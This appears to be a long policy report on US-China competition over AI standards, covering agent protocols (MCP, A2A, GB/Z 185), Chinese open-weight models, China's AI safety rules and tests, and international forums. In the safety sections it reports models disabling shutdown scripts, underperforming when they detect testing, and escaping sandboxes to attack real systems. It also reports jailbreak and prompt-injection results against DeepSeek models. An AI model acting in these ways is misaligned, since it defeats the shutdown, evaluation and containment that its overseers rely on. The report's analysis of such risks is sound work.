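Products can set standards much faster than committees can. Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects AI models to tools, in November 2024, and OpenAI announced support for it in March 2025. If SC 42 had started a project on the day MCP was published, its normal deadline for reaching a final vote would have been November 2027. A committee can still standardize a product's format later. Adobe released PDF in 1993, and ISO made it an international standard in 2008, when the format was already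 too widely used for ISO to change how it worked.

### What Chinese open-weight models spread

China's best chance of setting standards through products is probably its open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. In July 2025 it launched an International Open Source AI Cooperation Initiative at its main AI conference. The Shanghai government's *Key global AI governance initiatives unveiled at WAIC 2025* (2025) describes open source as a way to bridge the world's digital divides. Zhu and colleagues add that China also uses open source to work around American export controls on hardware and depend less on American software. They trace the strategy back to the mid-2000s.

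In June 2026, the US government gave foreign companies a good reason to use these models. On 12 June it applied export controls to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, according to Financial Express' *What is WAICO?* Anthropic had to restrict foreign nationals' access and, because it couldn't immediately check users' nationality, suspended access more broadly. The controls ended on 30 June. They would not have interrupted a foreign company's use of a Chinese model it had downloaded and was running on its own computers.

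That company would still depend on the Chinese developer for the next version, and perhaps on another supplier for computers. Moonshot AI describes its Kimi K3, unveiled that July, as the world's largest open-source model, but says it trails Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol overall. Few organisations own enough hardware to run a model of that size, so most users would have to rent the hardware from a cloud company.

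The figures on use are large but hard to interpret. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study by researchers from MIT, Hugging Face and elsewhere, analysed download records for 851,000 models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. Chinese developers accounted for about 17% of downloads in the year to August 2025, and American developers for just under 16%. In September 2025, Alibaba claimed that its open models had been downloaded more than 600 million times and used to make over 170,000 derivative models. These figures are more than a year old, and companies in both countries have released several new models since.

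Hugging Face counts a download when certain files are requested, so a company that starts a hundred servers may be counted a hundred times, while one that downloads a model once and serves a million customers is counted once. Copies downloaded from other sites aren't counted. The number of derivative models has a similar problem, because a weekend experiment counts as much as a national project.

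Deployments by named organisations are better evidence, though there are fewer of them. Airbnb's chief executive said in October 2025 that the company relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen for customer service, alongside models from other developers. The next month AI Singapore, a government-backed programme, released a Southeast Asian language model built on Qwen. AI Singapore had built earlier versions on models from Meta and Google, so it could presumably switch again.

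Building on Qwen does settle some technical choices for the engineers in Singapore. They inherit its architecture, which their software and chips have to support, and its tokenizer, which divides text into pieces and affects how much computation the model needs to handle Thai or Burmese. They also have to follow its licence, but such licences usually give the model's developer little control. Alibaba uses the Apache licence for many Qwen models, and DeepSeek released its R1 model under the MIT licence. Both licences come from the United States and allow almost any use. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2, an earlier model, was slightly stricter and required very large commercial products to display the model's name.

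Users inherit a model's default behaviour too. Zhu and colleagues point out that Chinese AI products must respect "socialist core values", so developers have to filter their products' output. Some of this restraint is built into the weights, but a capable user can train it away. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of R1 that it had retrained to answer questions the original avoided on subjects such as Tiananmen Square. Most small companies won't retrain a model, so the defaults probably affect them more than they affect a government with its own engineers.

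Other software communicates with a model through an interface that is separate from the weights, and for this the leading Chinese developers have mostly copied American formats. In its documentation, DeepSeek instructs programmers to use OpenAI's software kit with a different web address and key. Alibaba and Moonshot also offer OpenAI-compatible interfaces. DeepSeek and Moonshot accept Anthropic's format too, so programmers can use their models inside Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code. People who run a Chinese model privately often end up using OpenAI's format as well, because vLLM, a popular program that began at Berkeley and serves open models, offers a server that uses it.

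The standard for connecting software to AI models is still largely American, even when the model is Chinese. This has helped Chinese companies win customers, who can try DeepSeek by changing a few lines of code, but those customers can leave just as easily. Download counts are therefore weak evidence that China is setting a standard in the sense that Wi-Fi's backers did.

### One tool call under three designs

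Competition over how AI systems connect now extends to agents, AI programs that take actions for a user. Agents need ways to identify themselves, find each other and call tools. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) and Google's Agent2Agent (A2A) cover some of these functions, while China's GB/Z 185 series covers all of them.

The July 2026 specification, Model Context Protocol (2026), gives the example of an assistant that needs the weather in New York. Under MCP, the call goes as follows.

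1. The assistant's software sends a "tools/list" request to a server, which returns a list of the tools it offers.
2. The model picks the weather tool. The software sends a "tools/call" request containing the tool's name, "get_weather", and the location, New York.
3. The server runs the tool and returns the result, or replies that it needs more information first. In the specification's example it asks for the user's GitHub username, which is an odd thing to need for a forecast. The software then repeats the call under a new request number, adding the username and a short piece of text that the server sent with its question. That text contains the location in coded form, apparently so that the server doesn't have to remember the first request.

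MCP never requires the assistant to give an identity number of its own, and the protocol's rules for logging in to protected servers are optional.

A2A, which Google announced in April 2025, lets one agent pass work to another. To hand the question to a weather company's agent, the assistant first reads that agent's "card", a file listing its skills, its web address and the login methods it accepts, and then sends the request. The weather agent returns an answer or, for a longer job, a task whose progress the assistant can follow. The weather agent may well use MCP to get the forecast, so the two American protocols work together more than they compete.

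The Chinese series adds a good deal of administration before the call. MIIT's *AI Enters the “Era of Collaboration”!* (2026) explains the main steps:

1. Each agent registers with a service provider. Once the agent passes verification, the provider creates an account, assigns a code that belongs to that agent alone, and issues credentials with which it can prove its identity. The provider can later suspend or revoke them.
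2. The weather agent registers a description of what it can do, and the assistant finds it through a discovery service.
3. The two agents authenticate each other before they interact. The result also determines what each may access.
4. The weather agent calls the forecasting tool, again subject to identity and permission checks.

Part 1 of the series describes the overall architecture. The other six parts line up with the American protocols roughly like this:

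| Job | MCP | A2A | GB/Z 185 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify an agent | Optional login | Login methods listed on the card | Identity code (Part 2) and identity management (Part 3) |
| Describe what is on offer | List of tools | Agent card | Agent description (Part 4) |
| Find another agent | Not covered | Card at a web address | Discovery service (Part 5) |
| Pass work between agents | Not its main purpose | Messages and tasks | Direct, group or mixed interaction (Part 6) |
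| Call a tool | "tools/call" | Left to each agent | Tool invocation (Part 7) |

MIIT acknowledges MCP and A2A, but says that there is no consensus on either and that they don't fully meet the industry's needs. It does not say whether an existing MCP tool would work under Part 7, which sets its own data formats.

GB/Z 185 is closely related to a design from the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications. *ACPs* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) proposed a set of agent protocols and noted that MCP could be used for tool calling and A2A for interaction. In January 2026 Liu, Yu and colleagues submitted a new version, *Agent Collaboration Protocols Architecture for Internet of Agents*, to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. The new version divides the system into five domains. Four have the same names as the domains in GB/Z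 185 and the fifth has nearly the same name. Both designs also have the same three modes of interaction. The resemblance is too close to be a coincidence, but it isn't clear which design borrowed from the other.

The IETF version specifies what information must pass over each connection but does not require a particular protocol. If Part 7 is equally flexible, an agent could carry a Chinese identity code and still fetch the weather through MCP. If Part 7 requires its own formats, toolmakers will have to build a second connector or use software that translates between those formats and MCP.

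Other Chinese engineers seem happy to keep MCP. *MACP* (2026), a draft that China Telecom staff helped submit to the IETF, adds a management centre and a gateway for agents but uses MCP to connect to external resources. China could build much on top of MCP this way, as its model developers did with OpenAI's format.

### Who controls the American protocols

In June 2025, Google gave A2A to the Linux Foundation, an American non-profit that hosts open-source projects. That December, Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, which it had set up under the Linux Foundation with OpenAI and the payments company Block. Member companies fund the foundations and sit on their boards, while each protocol's maintainers make the technical decisions.

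Chinese companies can use both protocols freely and propose changes. Neither protocol has national delegations, so China cannot assemble a voting bloc as it might in ISO, but other countries cannot outvote it either. American companies have an advantage because they wrote the first versions, and their employees still do much of the maintenance.

*The TCP/IP Moment for AI Agents* (2026), an overview by the consultancy Techvisory, reports over 97 million monthly downloads of MCP's developer kits and more than 10,000 published servers. Anthropic announced the same figures when it donated the protocol, so they are the developer's own count. The download figure also includes downloads by automated systems, so it measures users no better than Hugging Face's figures do.

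Australia's Digital Transformation Agency, in its guidance on agents, expects government teams to list the protocols their systems need, and gives four examples: MCP, A2A, ACP and ANP. ACP began at IBM, and its developers merged it into A2A in 2025. *A survey of agent interoperability protocols* (2025) describes how it lets software reach agents through ordinary web requests. ANP is Chinese. Liu and colleagues credit it to an independent researcher, Gaowei Chang, so it didn't come from the state programme.

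The US government has not written a rival protocol. In February 2026 its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the US AI Safety Institute, announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative to support industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agent security and identity. That month NIST, the centre's parent agency, published a concept paper on how companies could apply existing login and authorisation methods to agents.

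NIST is therefore working on the same problem as Parts 2 and 3 of the Chinese series. A bank that receives an instruction from an agent needs to know whose agent it is, what it is allowed to do, and how to cut it off. The American approach starts with methods that companies already use and relies on those companies to agree, while the Chinese one gives each agent a centrally allocated code. China's system should make a misbehaving agent easier to trace if its operator registered it. It also gives whoever runs the registry some control over which agents can take part.

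### The Chinese series after publication

China has published the series, which was still being drafted in December 2025. PlusStd's *GB/Z 185.2-2026* (2026), a standards catalogue entry, dates the identity-code part to 22 May 2026. SAC presented all seven parts at a press conference on 26 June. They are guidance documents, so nobody has to follow them yet.

CESI led the drafting. MIIT says more than 70 companies took part, whereas Ma (2026), in *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列8项国家标准正式发布*, counts over 30 organisations, including Huawei and Tsinghua University. etnet also names Xiaomi, Lenovo, Kuaishou and ByteDance's cloud business, Volcano Engine. All the participants named in these reports are Chinese. Ma's headline refers to eight standards, but SAC and MIIT list seven.

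Pilots began before publication, and Ma reports that the first group of organisations won approval to test the protocols in December 2025. According to a state television report carried by Yicai, organisers of a meeting in Beijing in July 2026 marked the issue of over 2,000 identity codes to agents in important industries. That figure measures registration more than use, because an agent can have a code without ever exchanging a message with another company's agent.

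SAC wants feedback from pilot users before it makes the identity codes mandatory. SESEC's *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization* (2026) warns European companies that all agents operating in China may soon need a code that follows the Chinese standards. This requirement would burden foreign companies less than WAPI did, if they could register an agent without redesigning it. It would give China control over access to its market, even if every agent there kept calling tools through MCP.

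So far, China has done more to promote its standards abroad than to propose them formally. An English translation of the series appeared at the Shanghai AI conference in July 2026, and Yicai reports plans for Russian and Arabic versions and for promotion through ASEAN. At the same conference, the CAC and other organisations proposed a global initiative on trust and interoperability between agents. CADE's *China proposes global cooperation initiative for AI agents* (2026) says the initiative covers common standards, infrastructure, data protection and safety measures. The proposal could win diplomatic support for the Chinese approach, but it doesn't give programmers a protocol for connecting agents.

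SESEC thinks it highly likely that China will test the protocols at home and then propose them to ISO, IEC and the ITU. It had not seen such a proposal when it wrote about the June press conference. The closest thing is the university group's IETF draft, but anyone can submit a draft, and the IETF had not endorsed this one. It was due to expire on 2 August 2026 unless the group renewed it.

The series may spread more through Chinese services than through any of these bodies. *China Launches First National Standard Pilot for AI Agent Interoperability*, an unconfirmed report from the anonymous aggregator Daily News, lists the delivery company Meituan and the ride-hailing company Didi among 18 organisations backing a pilot, and mentions an open-source release of the protocol. If an assistant had to use the Chinese protocol to order a meal or a taxi in Beijing, foreign developers working there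 would have a commercial reason to support it. They would have much less reason in Jakarta, unless Chinese companies offered services there that people couldn't reach through MCP.

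## AI safety work inside China

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全), used in most Chinese policy on AI risk, means both "safety" and "security", so translators have to choose between them. China's standards authorities gave GB/T 45654-2025, the national standard for generative AI services, the English title "Basic security requirements". *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, mostly uses "safety" because the text seemed to be more about accidents and unforeseen problems than about deliberate abuse.

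*Anquan* covers more than either "safety" or "security" suggests. *Anquan* problems include a chatbot that endorses Taiwanese independence, the theft of a model's weights, a model that explains how to make a nerve agent, an AI agent that refuses to shut down, and the loss of access to foreign chips. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) lists supply cut-offs caused by other countries' export controls among the risks inherent in AI. When a Chinese official promises to strengthen AI *anquan*, the promise may cover censorship, catastrophic risk or both. The tests that developers are required to run are more informative than such promises.

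### The generative AI security requirements

The national standard GB/T 45654-2025 took effect on 1 November 2025. It applies mainly to services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes most public chatbots. The 41 organisations that drafted it include DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud, MiniMax and a research institute of the police ministry.

The standard names 31 risks, in five groups:

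| Group | Number of risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, gender, age or health |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright infringement, leaked trade secrets |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Defamation, breach of privacy, harm to health |
| Failures in sensitive services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate medical information |

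The tests follow a model from its training data to its answers.

1. Before collecting data from a website or supplier, the developer checks a random sample. If more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", the developer may not use that source. The developer repeats the check after collecting the data.
2. The developer filters all the training data. An assessor then examines at least 4,000 items by hand for each type of data, such as text or images, and at least 96% must be clean. An automated check covers at least a tenth of the data and requires 98%.
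3. The developer builds a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and updates it monthly. At least 90% of the sampled answers must be free of all 31 risks.
4. Two further banks, of at least 500 questions each, test refusals. The model should refuse the questions in one bank and answer those in the other. Tech Jacks Solutions, a vendor's website and so a weak source, gives the sample as 300 questions from each bank. The model may wrongly answer at most 15 of the first 300 and wrongly refuse at most 15 of the second.

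The question bank gives extra weight to politics and discrimination. Each of the 17 risks in the first two groups needs at least 50 questions, while each of the other 14 needs only 20. The minimum for all the risks is therefore

$$17 \times 50 + 14 \times 20 = 1{,}130.$$

At least 400 of these questions concern the eight "core values" risks. The developer can decide how to distribute the last 870 needed to reach 2,000.

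The questions a model should answer must include some on China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", so a model can't pass by refusing to discuss politics altogether. A developer therefore has to teach the model what it may say about these subjects as well as when to refuse.

The standard leaves the wording of the questions to developers, but one of the bodies that helped draft it also helped write a set of sample questions, which shows how that body understood the task. The set's publishers marketed it as a supplement to the standard. According to the China Media Project, a research group that studies the Chinese media, the questions treat advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power and Taiwan's democratisation as "undermining national unity". They also allow academic research or public art to count as terrorism or extremism.

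The list of 31 risks doesn't mention weapons of mass destruction or a model escaping control. Instructions for making a weapon would presumably fall under the catch-all for illegal content, but an assessor would be checking whether an answer contains something forbidden, not how much the model would help somebody build the weapon. A single pass rate is also a poor measure of rare, severe harms. If an assessor asked all 2,000 questions and 50 of them concerned terrorism, a model could fail all 50 and lose only 2.5 percentage points.

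The standard does require some ordinary security work. Developers must check models for hidden backdoors, monitor inputs for attacks and keep the training environment separate from the one that serves users.

The standard is voluntary and gets its force from the 2023 measures on generative AI, which require providers of these services to pass a security assessment and register with the CAC before release, as Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, explain. (One of the paper's co-authors, Geng Hong of Fudan University, appears to be the Hong Geng listed among the standard's drafters. The list also has an An Qing, probably the Alibaba expert who leads the international specification TS 25568.)

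It is harder to know how strictly the CAC applies the tests. CSET's translators doubt that the more demanding measures are enforceable when Chinese companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly. CSET's *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* (2025) adds that China's standards body has become less transparent. The authorities issued this standard on 25 April 2025, for example, but didn't put it online until 30 June.

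### Loss of control and weapons in TC260's frameworks

Catastrophic risks appear in a different series of documents, the AI Safety Governance Framework, which TC260 first published in September 2024 and has updated every September since. The CAC guides the work. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that the annual updates let the CAC keep its influence without issuing more binding law.

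Framework 2.0, from 2025, pairs nearly thirty risks with technical countermeasures. In a Carnegie Endowment analysis, *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) consider the framework's weapons section perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that training a modern AI model also gives it dangerous knowledge. According to China Daily, the framework warns that extremists could use a model to learn how to make nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and even to design and manufacture them. It also notes that some models can look up information in outside documents.

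Framework 2.0 recommends removing sensitive material on such weapons from the training data. This should limit what a model learns in training, but does much less to limit what it can look up. Framework 2.0 is weaker still on open-weight models. It recognises that criminals could use them to train malicious versions and that defects in one model can spread to others built on it. It proposes to "strengthen" the assessment of how such flaws spread, which Sheehan and Singer call unsatisfying.

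To prevent loss of control, Framework 2.0 calls for people to keep the final decision at critical stages, and for "circuit breakers" and one-click controls for extreme situations. It doesn't explain how to build a control that a capable model could not get around. The measures are sensible for a factory robot, but they depend on a working off switch, which people might not have in the more worrying scenarios.

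Framework 2.0 also introduced a way to grade risks by how intelligent a system is, what people use it for and how widely they use it. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* reports five levels of risk. Ten days after releasing the framework, TC260 invited organisations to help turn this scheme into a formal standard.

Framework 3.0 followed on 14 September 2026. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) lists two bodies connected with the CAC among those that prepared the framework, alongside research institutes and companies. Framework 3.0 goes further than its predecessor on loss of control, mostly by describing past incidents. Some models had reportedly disabled the scripts meant to shut them down. Others had deliberately done worse on tests after detecting that they were being evaluated, or had broken out of a test environment and attacked real systems to improve their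 scores. The framework concludes that such behaviour creates new problems for interrupting models and for trusting evaluations of them. Its preface adds that AI has begun to show a "self-accelerating" tendency as models help to improve themselves, and that AI may advance beyond what humans can predict and control.

The new edition also has an appendix on managing the risks of AI agents. It recommends giving each agent an identity and as few permissions as possible, and requiring a person to approve dangerous actions. It also recommends that operators withdraw a retired agent's credentials and stop any processes left running. OhmyNews, a South Korean news site, compares these steps to hiring, supervising and dismissing an employee.

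All three editions are voluntary guidance, and nobody checks whether companies follow them. The 2026 edition describes promoting AI innovation as the first priority, in the same paragraph that calls for work on shared principles for catastrophic risks. Sheehan and Singer nevertheless think the 2025 edition was written mainly for Chinese officials and developers, partly because TC260 released it at a domestic cybersecurity event a week before the UN General Assembly. If they are right, the 2025 edition is a better guide to future Chinese rules than a diplomatic statement would be.

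### From guidance to binding rules

TC260 published a draft "AI Safety Standards System" in January 2025, four months after the first framework. It sets out the existing and future standards needed to put the framework into practice. The content-labelling standards were among the first to take effect. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) noted that the plans included frontier risks. Concordia AI, a social enterprise based in Beijing and Singapore that works on AI safety, is one of the main English-language sources on the subject and takes part in much of the work it reports.

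The committee now has a more senior advocate for work on frontier risks. Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, chairs TC260's working group on AI safety, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. At the group's first meeting, on 31 March 2026, he called on it to anticipate frontier risks and explore ways for countries to recognise each other's test results. His vice-chairs come from the national cybersecurity emergency centre, a police ministry institute and other state bodies. TC260's priorities for 2026 were broader, covering data protection, agents, "guardrails" and services that imitate people.

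AI agents have attracted the most rule-making. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes a 90-page TC260 report that identifies 11 threats from agents and proposes eight new standards. In May 2026 the CAC, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry issued a policy that names "operational loss of control" as a risk. Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’* reports that the policy requires developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. China has also begun drafting a mandatory standard for agent safety, which Concordia's chief executive, Brian Tse, describes as the first of its kind in the world.

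The legal force of these measures varies a good deal:

| Measure | Legal force | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI measures, 2023 | Binding | The CAC, before release |
| GB/T 45654-2025 | Voluntary, but supports the CAC's assessment | The developer or an outside assessor, then the CAC |
| Frameworks 2.0 and 3.0 | Guidance | Nobody |
| Emergency response guidelines, 2025 | Guidance | The provider itself |
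| AI companion rules, 2026 | Binding | The CAC and other regulators |
| Agent policy, May 2026 | Government policy, with duties in general terms | The agencies that issued it |
| Agent safety standard | Mandatory once issued | Not settled while it is a draft |

The AI companion rules are the clearest binding safety measure China added in 2026. They ban virtual-partner services for minors and require a parent's consent before a child under 14 can use an AI companion. The rules address emotional dependence and manipulation, but they don't cover weapons or AI systems that escape human control.

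China's revised Cybersecurity Law has a new clause on AI, but the clause adds no new legal requirements, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*. The emergency response guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and set out what a provider should do before, during and after an incident. Concordia noted that the guidelines mention frontier risks only briefly.

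### What the companies promise and publish

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments. The signatories included Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance, DeepSeek, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai). The AI Industry Alliance, which belongs to the state research academy CAICT, organised the pledge. The companies promised to assess models before release, keep testing them afterwards, including with simulated attacks, and fix vulnerabilities promptly.

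CnAISDA, China's counterpart to an AI safety institute, presented an updated version of voluntary AI safety commitments for companies at the Shanghai AI conference in July 2025. The new version gave more attention to the misuse of AI in "frontier fields". Zhang and colleagues report that five new companies signed it, but AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* found DeepSeek missing from the second list of signatories. No one publishes checks on whether companies keep the commitments.

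Western developers make more specific promises in safety frameworks like Google DeepMind's, which tie protections to how dangerous a model's abilities are. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) listed such frameworks for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Its companion, *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025), found no public safety framework for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud.

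The institute campaigns for stricter controls on AI and bases these ratings largely on what companies disclose, so the ratings miss work that a company keeps private. DeepSeek, for example, has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and offensive cyber abilities but hasn't published the results. Outsiders can't learn from such tests how DeepSeek would respond to a bad result or what it would count as one. Having a framework also didn't guarantee a good rating. In the same edition, the institute gave all three Chinese companies, as well as Meta and xAI, overall grades in the D range.

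Some companies have become more open since then. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #25* treats the stock market filings of Z.ai and MiniMax as a new source on how the two companies describe safety. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026), an opinion column in the Korea Times, cites a recent DeepSeek paper, co-written by the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, which warns that agents' behaviour can be "untrustworthy". Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported in autumn 2026 that ByteDance had a new safety department, that Z.ai had released its GLM-5.3 model in stages, and that Moonshot had curbed Kimi's use for cyberattacks. A staged release lets a developer watch for problems before everyone has access, but it is less useful once anyone can download the weights, because the developer can't recall them.

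Not everyone in the industry thinks such precautions are urgent. Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the kind of risk that American companies were debating. He said Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" before they could feel that risk too, though he acknowledged a need for balance. This view may explain some of the limited disclosure better than secrecy does, since a company that believes its models are behind has little reason to test them for the most extreme abilities.

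### Tests by Chinese laboratories

The most detailed Chinese attempt at such tests comes from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed non-profit. In July 2025 the laboratory and Concordia AI published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which they offered as a template for developers.

1. Before training, the developer predicts what the new model will be able to do, using the way earlier models improved as they grew.
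2. During development and before release, the developer tests the model for dangerous abilities. For biology, the framework uses WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, and LAB-Bench, which covers tasks from biological research.
3. A model that reaches a "yellow line", an early warning, needs stronger protections and further review before work continues.
4. A model that reaches a "red line" poses an unacceptable risk. The developer may have to restrict its development or keep it from the public. One red line for biology is making harmful biological agents easier to acquire and spread.
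5. After release, the developer keeps monitoring the model.

Unlike GB/T 45654, this procedure assesses what a person could do with the model's help. The tests are imperfect evidence of this. A high score on WMDP-Bio shows that a model contains dangerous information, but somebody making a pathogen would also need materials and practical skill.

The laboratory published test results for Chinese and foreign models alongside the framework. No model crossed a red line, and none reached a yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. Most reached the yellow line for persuasion and manipulation, and the testers could not rule out that most had also reached it for biology and chemistry. The laboratory used Inspect, the British AI Security Institute's testing software, which makes it easier for foreign researchers to understand the procedure and repeat parts of it. However, two laboratories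 using the same software may still choose questions of different difficulty.

Concordia AI, which runs a separate Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, reported in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. It relaunched the platform in Shanghai on 19 July, and by August it was reporting that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. The indices come from Concordia's own tests, so they depend on its choice of benchmarks and are not an official finding.

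In November 2025, CAICT reported on tests of 15 code-writing models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen series and gave two of them its highest rating, high risk, according to Zhang and colleagues. One measure was how often people without expertise could get a model to produce complete attack code. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, which seems to describe the same evaluation, says that most of the models lacked sufficient safeguards. The two accounts are compatible if CAICT didn't rate models high risk for weak safeguards alone.

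CAICT also appears to have written the wider safety report covered in the same newsletter. The report says artificial general intelligence could escape control, but gives the problem medium-to-low priority because it is unlikely in the near term. Framework 3.0's warnings are stronger, which suggests that Chinese state bodies either disagree about the urgency or became more worried during 2026.

The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, known as Beijing-AISI, does more technical research. It is led by Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who also helps lead CnAISDA. *PandaGuard* (2025), by Shen, Zhao and colleagues including Zeng, tested 19 ways of tricking models into giving harmful answers, and 12 defences, on 49 models. It found that no defence was best on every measure. It also found that automated judges often disagreed about whether an answer was harmful,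 so a model's pass rate on such a test could depend on which judge was used.

Chinese research on AI safety appears to extend beyond a few isolated projects. In May 2024, Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* found nearly 15 Chinese technical papers a month on frontier safety over the previous six months and identified 11 key research groups. The papers' subjects included the misuse of models in biology and chemistry, methods for making models "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, and tests for power-seeking. The count depends on which papers qualify as "frontier safety", and it doesn't show whether Chinese developers used the results. Concordia has since published newer editions, the latest in July 2026.

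### Tests by foreign governments

In September 2025 the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published tests of three DeepSeek models. When testers used a common method of getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. Agents built on the same DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely as those built on American models to follow malicious instructions hidden in their tasks.

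CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, and the commerce secretary presented the results as a reason not to rely on foreign AI. The testers' choice of models and attacks therefore calls for some caution, but that choice can't easily explain such a large gap. The gap is also consistent with the Chinese standard's priorities, since a model could pass GB/T 45654's refusal tests and still comply when an attacker disguises the request.

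A 2026 test of Moonshot's Kimi K3 came closer to showing loss of control. During a cybersecurity exercise, the model exploited a loophole in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. The Korea Times credits the finding to an American company, Frontier Security, but *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, credits the British AI Security Institute. Either way, the result weakens Xu's suggestion that Chinese models might not be advanced enough to pose such problems. On 1 September, Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, had called for particular vigilance about frontier models that bypass sandboxes and attack real systems.

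### Safety, censorship or intention

Alex Colville of the China Media Project argues that the Chinese idea of AI safety is mainly political. He points out that 10 of the 17 companies behind the 2024 commitments also helped to write GB/T 45654, so they knew what the authorities meant by *anquan* when they promised to deliver it. He also asked chatbots in English to recommend exchange programmes on Uyghur culture. Models from Zhipu and DeepSeek listed none and praised the government's work to preserve minority cultures, while Alibaba's Qwen recommended some, along with government-sponsored ones.

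The argument is strong on the rules that Beijing enforces. A developer that wants to sell a chatbot in China has to test it for separatist content, but faces no comparable requirement to test whether it could help make a virus. Colville's reading of the commitments is less convincing. Any Chinese chatbot company has to satisfy the censors, so helping to write the content rules is little evidence of what it meant by a promise to test for other dangers. A political motive also doesn't explain why the Shanghai AI Laboratory tests for biological weapons or why TC260 describes models that sabotage their own shutdown.

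Kendra Schaefer, a technology analyst at the consultancy Trivium China, thinks Beijing takes AI risk seriously but won't accept that China's own progress is the problem (*China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*). Tse told Reuters that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks but differ on how to frame and rank them (CNA, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*). He has an interest in that conclusion because he runs an organisation that helped write the leading Chinese risk framework, but China's official planning partly supports it. In February 2025 the government added AI security incidents to its National Emergency Response Plan, alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Two months later Xi Jinping called for AI monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems.

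Very little of this work imposes binding requirements, which is a better objection to the optimistic view. AI Frontiers calls the Shanghai tests a significant step, but considers China's safety work far less mature than America's and says Beijing gives frontier safety a lower priority than growth. Zhang and colleagues recommend that regulators start requiring catastrophic-risk evaluations and make frontier developers maintain safety policies, which suggests that Chinese law does not yet require either. Western developers' frameworks also began as voluntary promises, but California has required large developers to publish and follow theirs since January 2026.

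The mandatory agent standard could change this more than another framework would. If it requires developers to show that an agent stays inside its sandbox and stops when told to, China will have a binding test for one kind of loss of control. The standard will do little to prevent accidents if it mostly requires identity codes and activity logs.

Schaefer thinks only a major security incident could change Beijing's mind about releasing open-weight models. Based on China's response to Covid-19, she expects Beijing would then close itself off rather than share what had happened.

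## Chinese participation in Western-led AI safety forums

Chinese officials have taken part in the Western-led AI safety summits since the first, at Bletchley Park in 2023, where China signed the summit declaration. China has been much less visible in the technical work that followed. It was not a founding member of the network in which national safety institutes compare test methods. By mid-2025, only three Chinese companies had signed the commitments that AI developers made at the Seoul summit.

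### The record, forum by forum

Most of the record up to mid-2025 comes from two 2025 publications. DigiChina, a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy, published *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?*, and the Carnegie Endowment published Singer, Elmgren and Guest's paper *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*.

| Forum | Who took part from China | What they signed or did | What they did not sign or join |
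|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley summit, November 2023 | Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology, with a group of academics | Bletchley Declaration | – |
| Seoul summit, May 2024 | Government representatives | No government signature | Statement calling for a network of safety institutes |
| Paris summit, February 2025 | Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing, as Xi Jinping's special envoy | Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | – |
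| New Delhi summit, February 2026 | Rank of delegation unclear | Reportedly endorsed the summit declaration | – |
| Network of AI safety institutes, from November 2024 | Individual experts, at some of the first meetings | Nothing | Founding membership |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, from May 2024 | Zhipu AI, later 01.AI and MiniMax | The commitments | DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent had not signed by mid-2025 |
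| International AI Safety Report, January 2025 | Three senior scientists and one member of the writing team | Advice and drafting | – |

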